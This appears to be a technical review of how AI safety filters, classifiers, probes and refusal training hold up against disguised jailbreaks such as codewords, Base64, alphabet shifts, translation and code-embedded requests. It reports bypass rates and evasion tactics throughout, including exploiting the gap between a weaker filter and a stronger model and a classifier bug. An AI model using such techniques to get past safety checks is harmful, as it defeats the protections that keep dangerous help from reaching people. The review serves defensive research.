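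Codewords leave the text readable, but they get past guards too. Yona and colleagues report that Doublespeak bypassed Llama Guard 3 8B 92% of the time. They don't give the number of prompts or the bypass rate for the same requests in plain words. But the guard blocked 98% of plain harmful prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test and 82% in Yang and colleagues', so the codewords probably account for most of the bypasses.

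No one appears to have published a test of Doublespeak on Llama Guard 4 or any later guard. The newer guard has done better on Base64. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 caught every Base64 attack, while OpenAI's moderation system and Meta's smaller PromptGuard caught none. But an attack counted as caught if Llama Guard 4 flagged either the prompt or the reply, so the result doesn't show that it read the encoded prompt. The harmless prompts in the test were ordinary instructions and role-play, so the test also doesn't show whether Llama Guard 4 would flag a harmless Base64 message.

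Llama Guard 4 was weaker against attacks in readable text. It caught between 49% and 67% of attacks in which another model kept rewording the request. It flagged 63% of the attacks in *BreakFun* (2025), which hide requests in simulated program code. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) worded its attacks as ordinary task instructions, which give a guard even less to detect. Every one got past OpenAI's moderation system, Prompt-Guard, a GPT-4o classifier and SmoothLLM.

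### Restoring the meaning first

If guards can detect harm in plain requests, one remedy is to undo the disguise before the guard checks the prompt. Yang and colleagues' DecipherGuard does this for three disguises. It tries to decode the prompt as Base64, translates it if it is in Zulu, and otherwise tries every shift of the alphabet until a language detector recognizes English. Llama Guard 3 then classifies the result. The researchers also fine-tuned the guard on examples of the attacks. The table shows the share of disguised harmful prompts that each system blocked.

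| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Shifted alphabet | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

Decoding accounts for only part of the improvement. Across all ten kinds of attack in the study, decoding alone raised the share blocked from 57.7% to 76.2%. If it affected only the three disguises in the table, the average gain on those was about 62 percentage points. But fine-tuning alone raised the overall share to 92.3%, and adding decoding raised it only to 94.1%. The fine-tuned guard may have learned to recognize the form of the attacks, since all its new training examples were jailbreaks and the test used the same kinds.

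Yang and colleagues measured false alarms only on plain English and did not measure how much time decoding adds. Their method also depends on knowing the possible codes in advance. A program can try all 25 shifts of the alphabet, but an arbitrary substitution has too many keys to try. The program could instead look for letter patterns or find the key in the prompt, but recognizing a key given through examples or in an unusual form may require a language model.

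Several defenses use a language model to work out what a prompt means. *SAID* (2025) has the protected model summarize the prompt as a set of core intentions, then checks whether the model refuses any of them. Using the same model helps against redefinition, because a model that can't work out that "piano" means "bicycle" when it summarizes the prompt will probably give harmless advice about pianos when it answers. However, each prompt needs one extra call for the summary and another for every intention. These calls multiply the computation needed to answer, which Xu and colleagues note is common among defenses that avoid retraining the model.

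A smaller filter model would use less computing power but might miss meanings that the protected model understands. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, small models usually failed to recover the full hidden request. Attackers can also exploit this difference in ability. Fairoze and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues summarize, wrote prompts that the target model could decipher but a filter with less computing power could not. These prompts got past four commercial systems and fourteen open guards. Fairoze and colleagues started from a theoretical result that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case.

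A filter can restore a prompt's original meaning correctly and still misjudge it. *BreakFun* proposes a defense in which a model copies out each part of a prompt and judges the parts separately. It correctly passed 99% to 100% of ordinary harmless prompts and 88% to 97% of borderline ones. But separate judgments could miss a harmful request that uses a codeword, because the definition and the question can each look harmless alone. Given "Piano means bicycle" and "How do I fix a piano?", the filter has to combine the two before judging them to see that the question is about a bicycle.

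*DoubtProbe* (2026) reconstructs the whole request and checks the result for harm. In one reported failure, a fluent attack kept its meaning through the reconstruction, but the system still answered it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) decodes Base64 and caught all 100 Base64 attacks in its tests, but at its normal threshold it caught none of the 60 attacks that split the request into structured pieces. A lower threshold caught all 60 with no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts, but it may not work for other attacks.

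None of these results measures how well restoration works on codewords. Restoration should be easiest when the prompt states the definition, since the filter can replace "piano" with "bicycle" throughout. When the filter has to infer the meaning from usage alone, a wrong guess could make a harmless prompt look harmful.

### False alarms

Filters have to read everyone's prompts, and most people aren't attacking the model. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts. Out of a million prompts, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged prompts, or about 0.9%, are attacks.

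In general, if a share $a$ of prompts are attacks, the filter catches a share $c$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of harmless prompts, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{ac}{ac + (1-a)f}$$

The table applies this formula to Yang and colleagues' results, again assuming that 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Alarms that are right |
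|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.7% | 0.13% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.2% | 0.90% | 0.4% |
| DecipherGuard | 94.1% | 1.12% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 28.7% | 26.75% | 0.01% |

DecipherGuard catches many more attacks than Llama Guard 3, but a smaller share of its alarms are correct. The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common attacks are, which varies between services. If 1 prompt in 100 were an attack, about 48% of the alarms from the filter in the first example would be correct.

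If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that catches 90% of attacks must flag no more than about 0.009% of harmless prompts for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Most of these studies are too small to measure a rate that low. *Reflex-Guard* reports no false alarms in 2,000 prompts, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. Confirming a rate below 0.009% would take more than 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

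A filter with many false alarms can still be useful if it sends the prompts it flags to a slower check instead of blocking them. That check could, for example, restore the prompt's intended meaning. If the filter flagged 1% of prompts, the other 99% would skip the slower check. This approach would suit ciphers, which are easy to flag without decoding them, but the filter might miss a fluent prompt that uses codewords.

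## Classifiers that read the prompt and the reply together

Even if a codeword prompt gets past every prompt filter, the developer can still check the model's reply. When the model answers in plain words, a filter on the reply can detect the harm however well the prompt hid it. Attackers therefore often tell the model to keep using the codewords in its answer.

### Why the reply is not enough

Suppose again that a model must not explain how to repair a bicycle. A prompt redefines "piano" to mean "bicycle" and "string" to mean "spoke", and the model replies, "Tighten each string a quarter turn, then check it again." Someone learning to tune a piano could get the same reply.

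If the model gives this reply 1,000 times a day, once after the codeword prompt and 999 times to people with pianos, a classifier that sees only the reply has to treat all 1,000 cases alike. It can block all of them or none. Making the classifier smarter doesn't help, because the information it needs is in the prompt. For a reply $y$ and the prompts $x$ that could have led to it,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid y) = \sum_x P(x \mid y)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, y)$$

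The left side is the best estimate a classifier can make from the reply alone, which here is 1 in 1,000. An exchange classifier instead estimates $P(\text{harm} \mid x, y)$, which is close to 1 for the codeword prompt and close to 0 for the others.

Most codes are less thorough than this. If the reply also mentions a rim or a brake, a classifier may detect that something is wrong from the reply alone.

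### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first system of this kind, from January 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained both on synthetic data. They wrote a "constitution", a set of rules listing what the classifiers should allow and block. The version for chemical weapons allowed explaining high-school chemistry but not obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote prompts and replies for each category. The researchers made more examples by translating these, rewording them and putting them into known jailbreaks, so the classifiers were trained on the same content in many forms.

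The output classifier read only the model's reply, without the prompt. After each token the model wrote, the classifier estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, so it could stop the model partway through.

The researchers anticipated coded replies and trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up coded communication or that would make the reply impossible to understand without the prompt. This could work well when a prompt states its code openly, but it is harder when the prompt conveys the code through usage or a riddle. A classifier that blocks codes too broadly will also block prompts involving card games and contracts.

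To test a prototype, Anthropic offered people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the strategies in their 113 reports got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

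A later version was practical. It cut the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while using 23.7% more computation. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty participant had found one universal jailbreak for this generation of classifiers.

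### Reading both sides

Further testing exposed the weakness of judging replies separately from prompts. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported a case in which attackers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". A reply about using food flavorings looks harmless without the prompt that redefines the phrase.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone, then checks the reply along with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

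The change should also help against scattered requests. A prompt that spreads a question through a long piece of code may look harmless, but the model often has to reassemble the question to answer it. The pieces then appear in the reply in a form like the ciphers the classifier had learned to block.

An exchange classifier still has to interpret the code correctly. Anthropic built this one from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and used it to protect the much larger Claude Opus 4. An attacker could look for a code that Opus could interpret but Haiku couldn't. Attackers can exploit the same gap in ability to get past prompt filters.

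Anthropic again paid people to attack both systems, this time with eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, a little less than half as many per query.

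The counts are too small to support much confidence in that ratio. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced

$$226{,}000 \times \frac{13}{695{,}000} \approx 4.2$$

vulnerabilities. If the number found follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the chance of finding two or fewer when the average is 4.2 is

$$e^{-4.2}\left(1 + 4.2 + \frac{4.2^2}{2}\right) \approx 21\%$$

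Allowing for uncertainty in the old rate raises the chance to about 25%. Anthropic would hope to see this result from a better classifier, but one that was no better could easily have produced it.

The development times are even less conclusive. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions at half the detail, and their inventors reported an average development time of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours, which could reflect one slow or unlucky participant.

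The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little, because earlier work had found that the system's robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. A better reason to expect an improvement is that a classifier can't decode a codeword whose definition it never sees.

### Escalating instead of refusing

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first classifier does not block any exchanges itself.

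If the first classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

In the system Anthropic tested, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting $c_2$ to 1 gives an average compute of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half of what running the second classifier on everything would use. The full system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but more than half of that improvement came from a newer, more efficient second classifier.

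In a cascade, the second classifier cannot catch an attack that the first one misses. If the first catches 90% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches only about 86%. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of the attacks it had collected from earlier testing.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its first classifier looks for a sensitive topic, such as biology, rather than for signs of a jailbreak. This should work well when the topic is obvious, but a question that appears to be about pianos would get past it unless the classifier could tell that the question was about something else.

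### Probes that run while the model writes

A probe can require far less computation than even a small classifier, because it reuses representations that the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

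Their probe joins the token's vectors from all the layers into one long vector, $\psi_t$, and turns it into a score. It then averages the scores of the last $M$ tokens:

$$z_t = u^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad \bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Training determines $u$ and $b$, and a higher score means that the exchange looks more harmful. Averaging stops a single high-scoring token from blocking a reply. With $M = 4$ and a threshold of 1, a harmless reply that mentions a bicycle once might score −2, −2, 6 and −2, which averages 0. A reply that gives repair instructions in codewords might score 2 on every token, which averages 2. Only the second reply crosses the threshold, although the first contains the highest single score.

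Anthropic used an average over 16 tokens in training. In live use it switched to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

Training such a probe presents another problem. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If half of the exchanges with a certain opening later turn harmful, ordinary training will teach the probe to give that opening a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers avoided this by weighting the penalty for each token:

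$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\bigl(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\bigr), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\sigma$ turns the averaged score into a probability, $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. With $\tau = 1$ and two tokens scored −3 and 3, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless and still learn to detect harm in what follows. This seems well suited to redefinition, since a definition may be harmless until the reply uses it.

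Probes may also handle codes better than separate classifiers do, because they read the protected model's own representations. A separate classifier has to infer that "piano" means "bicycle", but the protected model must already have inferred this if it is giving useful advice about bicycles. A probe also reads every layer and continues through the reply, so it could catch a meaning that the model inferred too late to trigger a refusal.

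On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. But the attacks were prerecorded, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, which suggests that it may have partly learned to recognize alarming words or subjects, like the simpler probes in earlier studies.

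Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its replies. This may be true on average, but in the code attack that Chua and colleagues measured, those representations showed little sign of harm until the reply began.

The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so Anthropic combined them. In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores:

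$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

An exchange that looks suspicious to the probe may therefore still go through if the classifier is confident that it is harmless.

### How much the final system improved

The table compares the four systems. The expected number of vulnerabilities assumes that participants would find them at the same rate as in the oldest design. Each system's cost is relative to the cost of that design.

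| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | Expected at the old rate | Cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 4.2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 10.6 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.7 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

No single row is conclusive, but together the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities, compared with the 18 to 19 expected at the older system's rate. If all four systems were equally robust, a result this uneven would occur less than 5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps. It is weaker than it looks, though, because one person's queries are not independent of each other, and because Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced half the questions for the last two systems.

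The clearest improvement is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone, and there is no sign that it is less robust.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic suggests in its summary. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month-long trial, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But Anthropic's newer version of the original design refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

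A rate of 0.05% is still very low, and much lower than most of the prompt filters achieved. But if 1 exchange in 10,000 were an attack, at least 80% of the blocks would be mistakes. In Jordan's test, Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 5 blocked a far larger share of borderline requests, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

The tests covered only eight questions at a time, all about weapons. Anthropic does not break down the results by kind of attack, so they don't show how well the system handles codewords. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but the tests did not cover every kind of attacker. The bounty program for the cascade had also found no universal jailbreak that matched an unprotected model's level of detail. Yet Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for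 the cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Ordinary software bugs can also defeat a good classifier. In the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply.

### Current deployments

Anthropic has since extended the design from weapons to cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a probe that reads all traffic and a trained language model that helps judge whatever the probe flags. On most of Anthropic's services, a blocked request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer.

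Several groups tested these safeguards before the release, some on Fable 5 and others on a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same protection.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one task, none universal |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
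| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Completed one difficult task and several simpler ones, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

The UK institute and the unnamed partner both tried single requests and got opposite results, probably because the partner used known jailbreaks, which Anthropic could train against, while the institute developed a new one. The institute couldn't reliably get the model to finish a long task, but it was still testing at the time of release, and it warned against treating the time it had taken as a measure of robustness.

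The bug bounty probably made the safeguards look stronger than they would be against a well-equipped attacker. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through direct access to the model, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards.

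10a Labs observed that the classifiers reacted to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared. Such a classifier should be harder to fool by renaming things. However, the evidence is one tester's impression from about 20 hours on a single task, and none of these reports includes a separate result for codewords.

Within days of Fable 5's release, someone publicly claimed that it had been jailbroken. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed the claim because getting past the model's own refusals does not disable the separate classifiers. That description of the system is correct, so a codeword attack that works on the model alone may still fail on the complete product.

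Researchers at Amazon found a more consequential bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that took the model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though that figure is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle requests disguised in a new way.

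Anthropic has also proposed a scale that would rate the severity of such jailbreaks from 0 to 4 (critical), according to how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, which leaves open whether there are less severe ones. The classifiers for that model produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Separately, Anthropic now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic also updated Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would block many fewer harmless requests. Fable 5.2, released in November, still has separate safeguards for both subjects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

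*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the largest outside test, tried four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, covering much more than cybersecurity and biology. Fixed disguises, which apply the same transformation every time, had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Anthropic's classifiers cover only a few subjects, so much of this resistance probably comes from the models' own training.

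## Training and monitoring the model itself

Anthropic's classifiers cover only a few subjects. On other subjects, the model's refusal training is the only defense a codeword prompt has to get past. One way to strengthen that training is to have the model work out what a request means before deciding whether to answer.

### Reasoning about the request first

If a codeword's new meaning emerges too late in the network to cause a refusal, reasoning gives the model another chance to refuse. If the model writes "the user wants to repair a bicycle" in its reasoning, those words enter the network at the first layer, so the model can apply its rules to them much as it would to a plain request.

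OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o1 model to recall written safety rules that are not in the prompt. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It put the relevant rules in front of each training prompt and recorded the model's reasoning and answer. It then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the recorded reasoning and answers. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which a second model, given the rules, scored the replies.

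In the announcement's main example, a user sends o1 a request encoded in ROT13, asking for help with avoiding the police and telling it not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the text, compares it with the rules and decides to refuse. This is one chosen example, and it uses a very common code. OpenAI gives no success rate for encoded requests. In Yona and colleagues' codeword test, the attack worked about half as well on o1 as on GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't have this training, resisted it about as well as o1. Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

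Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They took versions of Llama 3.1 with no safety training and trained them on 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones. Some models learned to refuse harmful requests immediately, while others learned to reason about the request, score the safety of their own reasoning, and then refuse. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

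| Attack | 8B, refusal only | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusal only | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| Self Cipher | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Request put in the past tense | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |

Despite its name, Self Cipher uses role play and examples in ordinary language, so the model has nothing to decode. The attack comes from *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023), in which Yuan and colleagues tested real ciphers as well. Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B also scored 0% on Self Cipher without reasoning training. The reasoning-training study is good evidence that training a model to reason about harmful requests improves safety more than training it on plain refusals to the same requests, but it didn't test ciphers or codewords.

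Wang and colleagues also argue that the refusal-only models already had enough knowledge to recognize the attacks. When they judged the 8B model by the best of 64 replies, the success rate of Self Cipher fell from 58% to 16.5%. The drop is weak evidence, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would produce at least one refusal in 64 replies about 96% of the time.

A model that writes out its reasoning may not act on it. In one example, a partly trained version gave its own reasoning the lowest possible safety score and then wrote the harmful answer. Training the model to base its reply on the score cut the success rate of the collected jailbreak prompts from 11% to 4.5%.

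*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behavior in written reasoning, separates two ways a model's reasoning can go wrong. The model may acknowledge that a request is harmful but decide to comply anyway, or it may argue that the request isn't harmful at all. If a word has been redefined, the model might make the second mistake by reasoning that "the user only mentioned pianos, so the rule about bicycles doesn't apply". Redefinition seems especially likely to cause this mistake, because the model can cite the harmless literal wording as a reason to comply.

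Wang and colleagues noticed that one rewording attack worked mostly by inventing roles and scenarios, so they added a guideline about these to the prompt. The attack's success rate on the 70B reasoning model fell from 58% to 4% without further training. A guideline telling the model to restate each request with the codewords replaced might work similarly, but they didn't test one.

In tests with real ciphers, reasoning generally helped models refuse requests in simple ciphers but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more vulnerable to combined ciphers.

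OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that o3 refused a question with an openly malicious purpose but fully answered one that sought the same information without the malice. OpenAI's newer training therefore focuses on the content of the answer. The model answers harmless questions in full and gives only general guidance where the subject is restricted. In principle, this should help against redefinition, because instructions for repairing a bicycle are the same whatever the user calls the bicycle. But if the model writes its answer in codewords, the grader used in training also needs to know what they mean.

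A model's written reasoning can itself leak harmful information if users can read it. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues therefore propose building the deliberation into the model's weights, so the model doesn't have to write it out. This approach could work badly for codewords and ciphers, because it removes the step that puts the request into plain words. Hiding the reasoning from users would prevent the leak and keep that step.

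### Strengthening the link between harm and refusal

Models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so they can recognize a harmful request and still answer it. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method that Chua and colleagues designed to close this gap. For each harmful training request, they measure how closely the model's vectors match the two directions and apply a penalty if either match is too weak:

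$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the match with the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the match with the refusal direction at the end of the template, and $m$ is the target for both. If the target is 0.5 and a request scores 0.6 for harmfulness but only 0.1 for refusal, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. For harmless requests, any positive match adds to the penalty.

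The researchers apply the same penalties to the average vector over the first 32 tokens of the reply. This could matter for redefinition, since the model may detect the harm only after it starts to answer. Other parts of the training teach ordinary refusals and keep replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first four rows give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last two give the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused. CoCoNot is another collection for measuring over-refusal. Preference training teaches a model to favor one of two replies to the same prompt.

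| | Original model | Refusal training | HARC | HARC and preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording by another model | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Nested fiction | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Request hidden in program code | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 | 6.0 |
| XSTest refusals | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| CoCoNot refusals | 7.4 | 27.5 | 8.1 | 19.5 |

HARC did about as well as refusal training against the rewording attack and better against the other three, with far less over-refusal. But it was much less effective against program code, the closest of the four to a cipher, than against the other attacks. It reduced the program-code attack's success rate only from 35% to 29%, while circuit breakers, a 2024 method that disrupts the representations of harmful requests, reduced it slightly further, to 27.7%. Chua and colleagues didn't test codewords or ciphers.

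The researchers explain that HARC amplifies a harmfulness signal that already exists, while requests hidden in code produce almost none of it before the model replies. A simpler explanation may be that the model never practiced on this attack, since the harmful training requests came from a standard collection that did not include it. The researchers suggest including such disguises when computing the two directions, but they haven't tested this. HARC seems likely to help against codewords only to the extent that the model already registers the hidden request as harmful. It seems likely to help less against ciphers, because encoding a request removed most of the sensitive-subject signal in the models Frank studied.

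Adding preference training cut the code attack's success rate to 6% but more than doubled refusals on CoCoNot. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the code attack's success rate from 34% to 19% but raised the rewording attack's from 14% to 35%. RepBend, another method in the comparison, let only 2.5% of code attacks succeed on Qwen, but the resulting model refused every harmless prompt in both collections.

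Larger models may need this kind of training more. The code attack worked on the original Llama-3.1-70B 68.8% of the time, about twice as often as on the 8B model. Chua and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better understanding of adversarial prompts. HARC reduced the attack's success rate on the 70B model to 24.2%, but Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know about HARC and adapt to it. Someone who can retrain the model can undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples, so it does little to protect open models from people willing to modify them.

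### Reading harmfulness from inside the model

If a model internally represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, a developer can also detect that representation without changing the model. Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built on their discovery of the harmfulness direction, uses the model's internal vector at the last token of the user's instruction. It checks whether this vector is closer to those of known harmful instructions or known harmless ones. The model has already computed the vector, so the check adds very little computation.

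On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It could also identify harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused. Latent Guard kept working after the researchers fine-tuned the model to accept harmful requests, because the fine-tuning changed the model's refusals much more than its recognition of harm. The jailbreaks tested used adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates, but not ciphers or codewords.

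Latent Guard should work best when an attack suppresses refusal but leaves the model's recognition of harm intact. Chua and colleagues found that many rewording and program-code attacks suppressed the harmfulness signal before the reply, so Latent Guard would probably miss them. Codewords are also harder to detect, because Latent Guard checks the last token of the instruction. If "piano" appears in the middle of a question, its new meaning has to reach that token first.

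Other detectors follow a prompt through every layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) introduced one called MTK, which uses a reference set of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, MTK ranks these prompts by how close their vectors are to the new prompt's vector, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. For example, if the three closest prompts are harmful and the fourth is harmless, the first rank in that average is 4. A separate program learns what these averages look like across the layers for harmless prompts and flags prompts with an unusual pattern.

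Zhang and colleagues expect most jailbreaks to resemble harmful requests in the earlier layers and harmless ones later, because a typical attack wraps a harmful request in text that gets the model to comply. A codeword prompt might do the opposite. Here is an illustration with invented positions:

| Prompt | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
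| Harmful request in a wrapper | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Codeword whose new meaning arrives late | 1 | 3 | 10 |

MTK learns only from harmless prompts, so it could flag the codeword prompt even though the pattern differs from that of other attacks. But if the new meaning never brings the prompt close to harmful ones, the positions would look ordinary throughout. None of the ten attacks in the study is a cipher or codeword attack, and the closest is probably translation into Zulu. MTK gave a randomly chosen Zulu attack a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 91% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. All four models were small and rather old.

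MTK held up much better than earlier detectors against attackers who knew how it worked. When Zhang and colleagues attacked four other detectors that read a model's internal signals, an average of 88% of attempts on Vicuna-7B got a harmful answer without raising an alarm, compared with 13% for MTK. However, attackers can't optimize directly against a list of positions, so the researchers used approximations, and a better one might succeed more often.

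MTK's reported false alarm rates are harder to interpret. At a threshold that caught 95% of one kind of attack, MTK flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words. SelfDefend, which uses another language model to check the prompt, flagged 55% of the harmless prompts containing alarming words. But MTK's reference set included 200 such prompts from OR-Bench, the same collection the test used, so MTK may do worse on others of this kind. The 5% rate is also too high for blocking flagged prompts outright. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1 alarm in 530 would be correct.

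### Is watching every layer enough?

Yona and colleagues suggest that codewords avoid refusal because their new meanings appear only in later layers. If so, a monitor should read every layer, so that it can at least detect a signal that is missing at layer 12 but present in later ones.

MTK can still respond to wording rather than meaning, as the probes in *False Sense of Security* did. Reading more layers gives a detector more information about meaning, but also more about words and style. Jailbreaks are often longer and stranger than ordinary prompts, so MTK may partly be detecting strangeness. A useful control would put harmless requests in the same wrappers as the harmful ones.

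The paired prompts about a bicycle and a cello would be a better test for redefinition. A detector that flags only the bicycle version must be using the meaning, because the words are the same. If it flags both or neither, monitoring every layer hasn't solved the problem.

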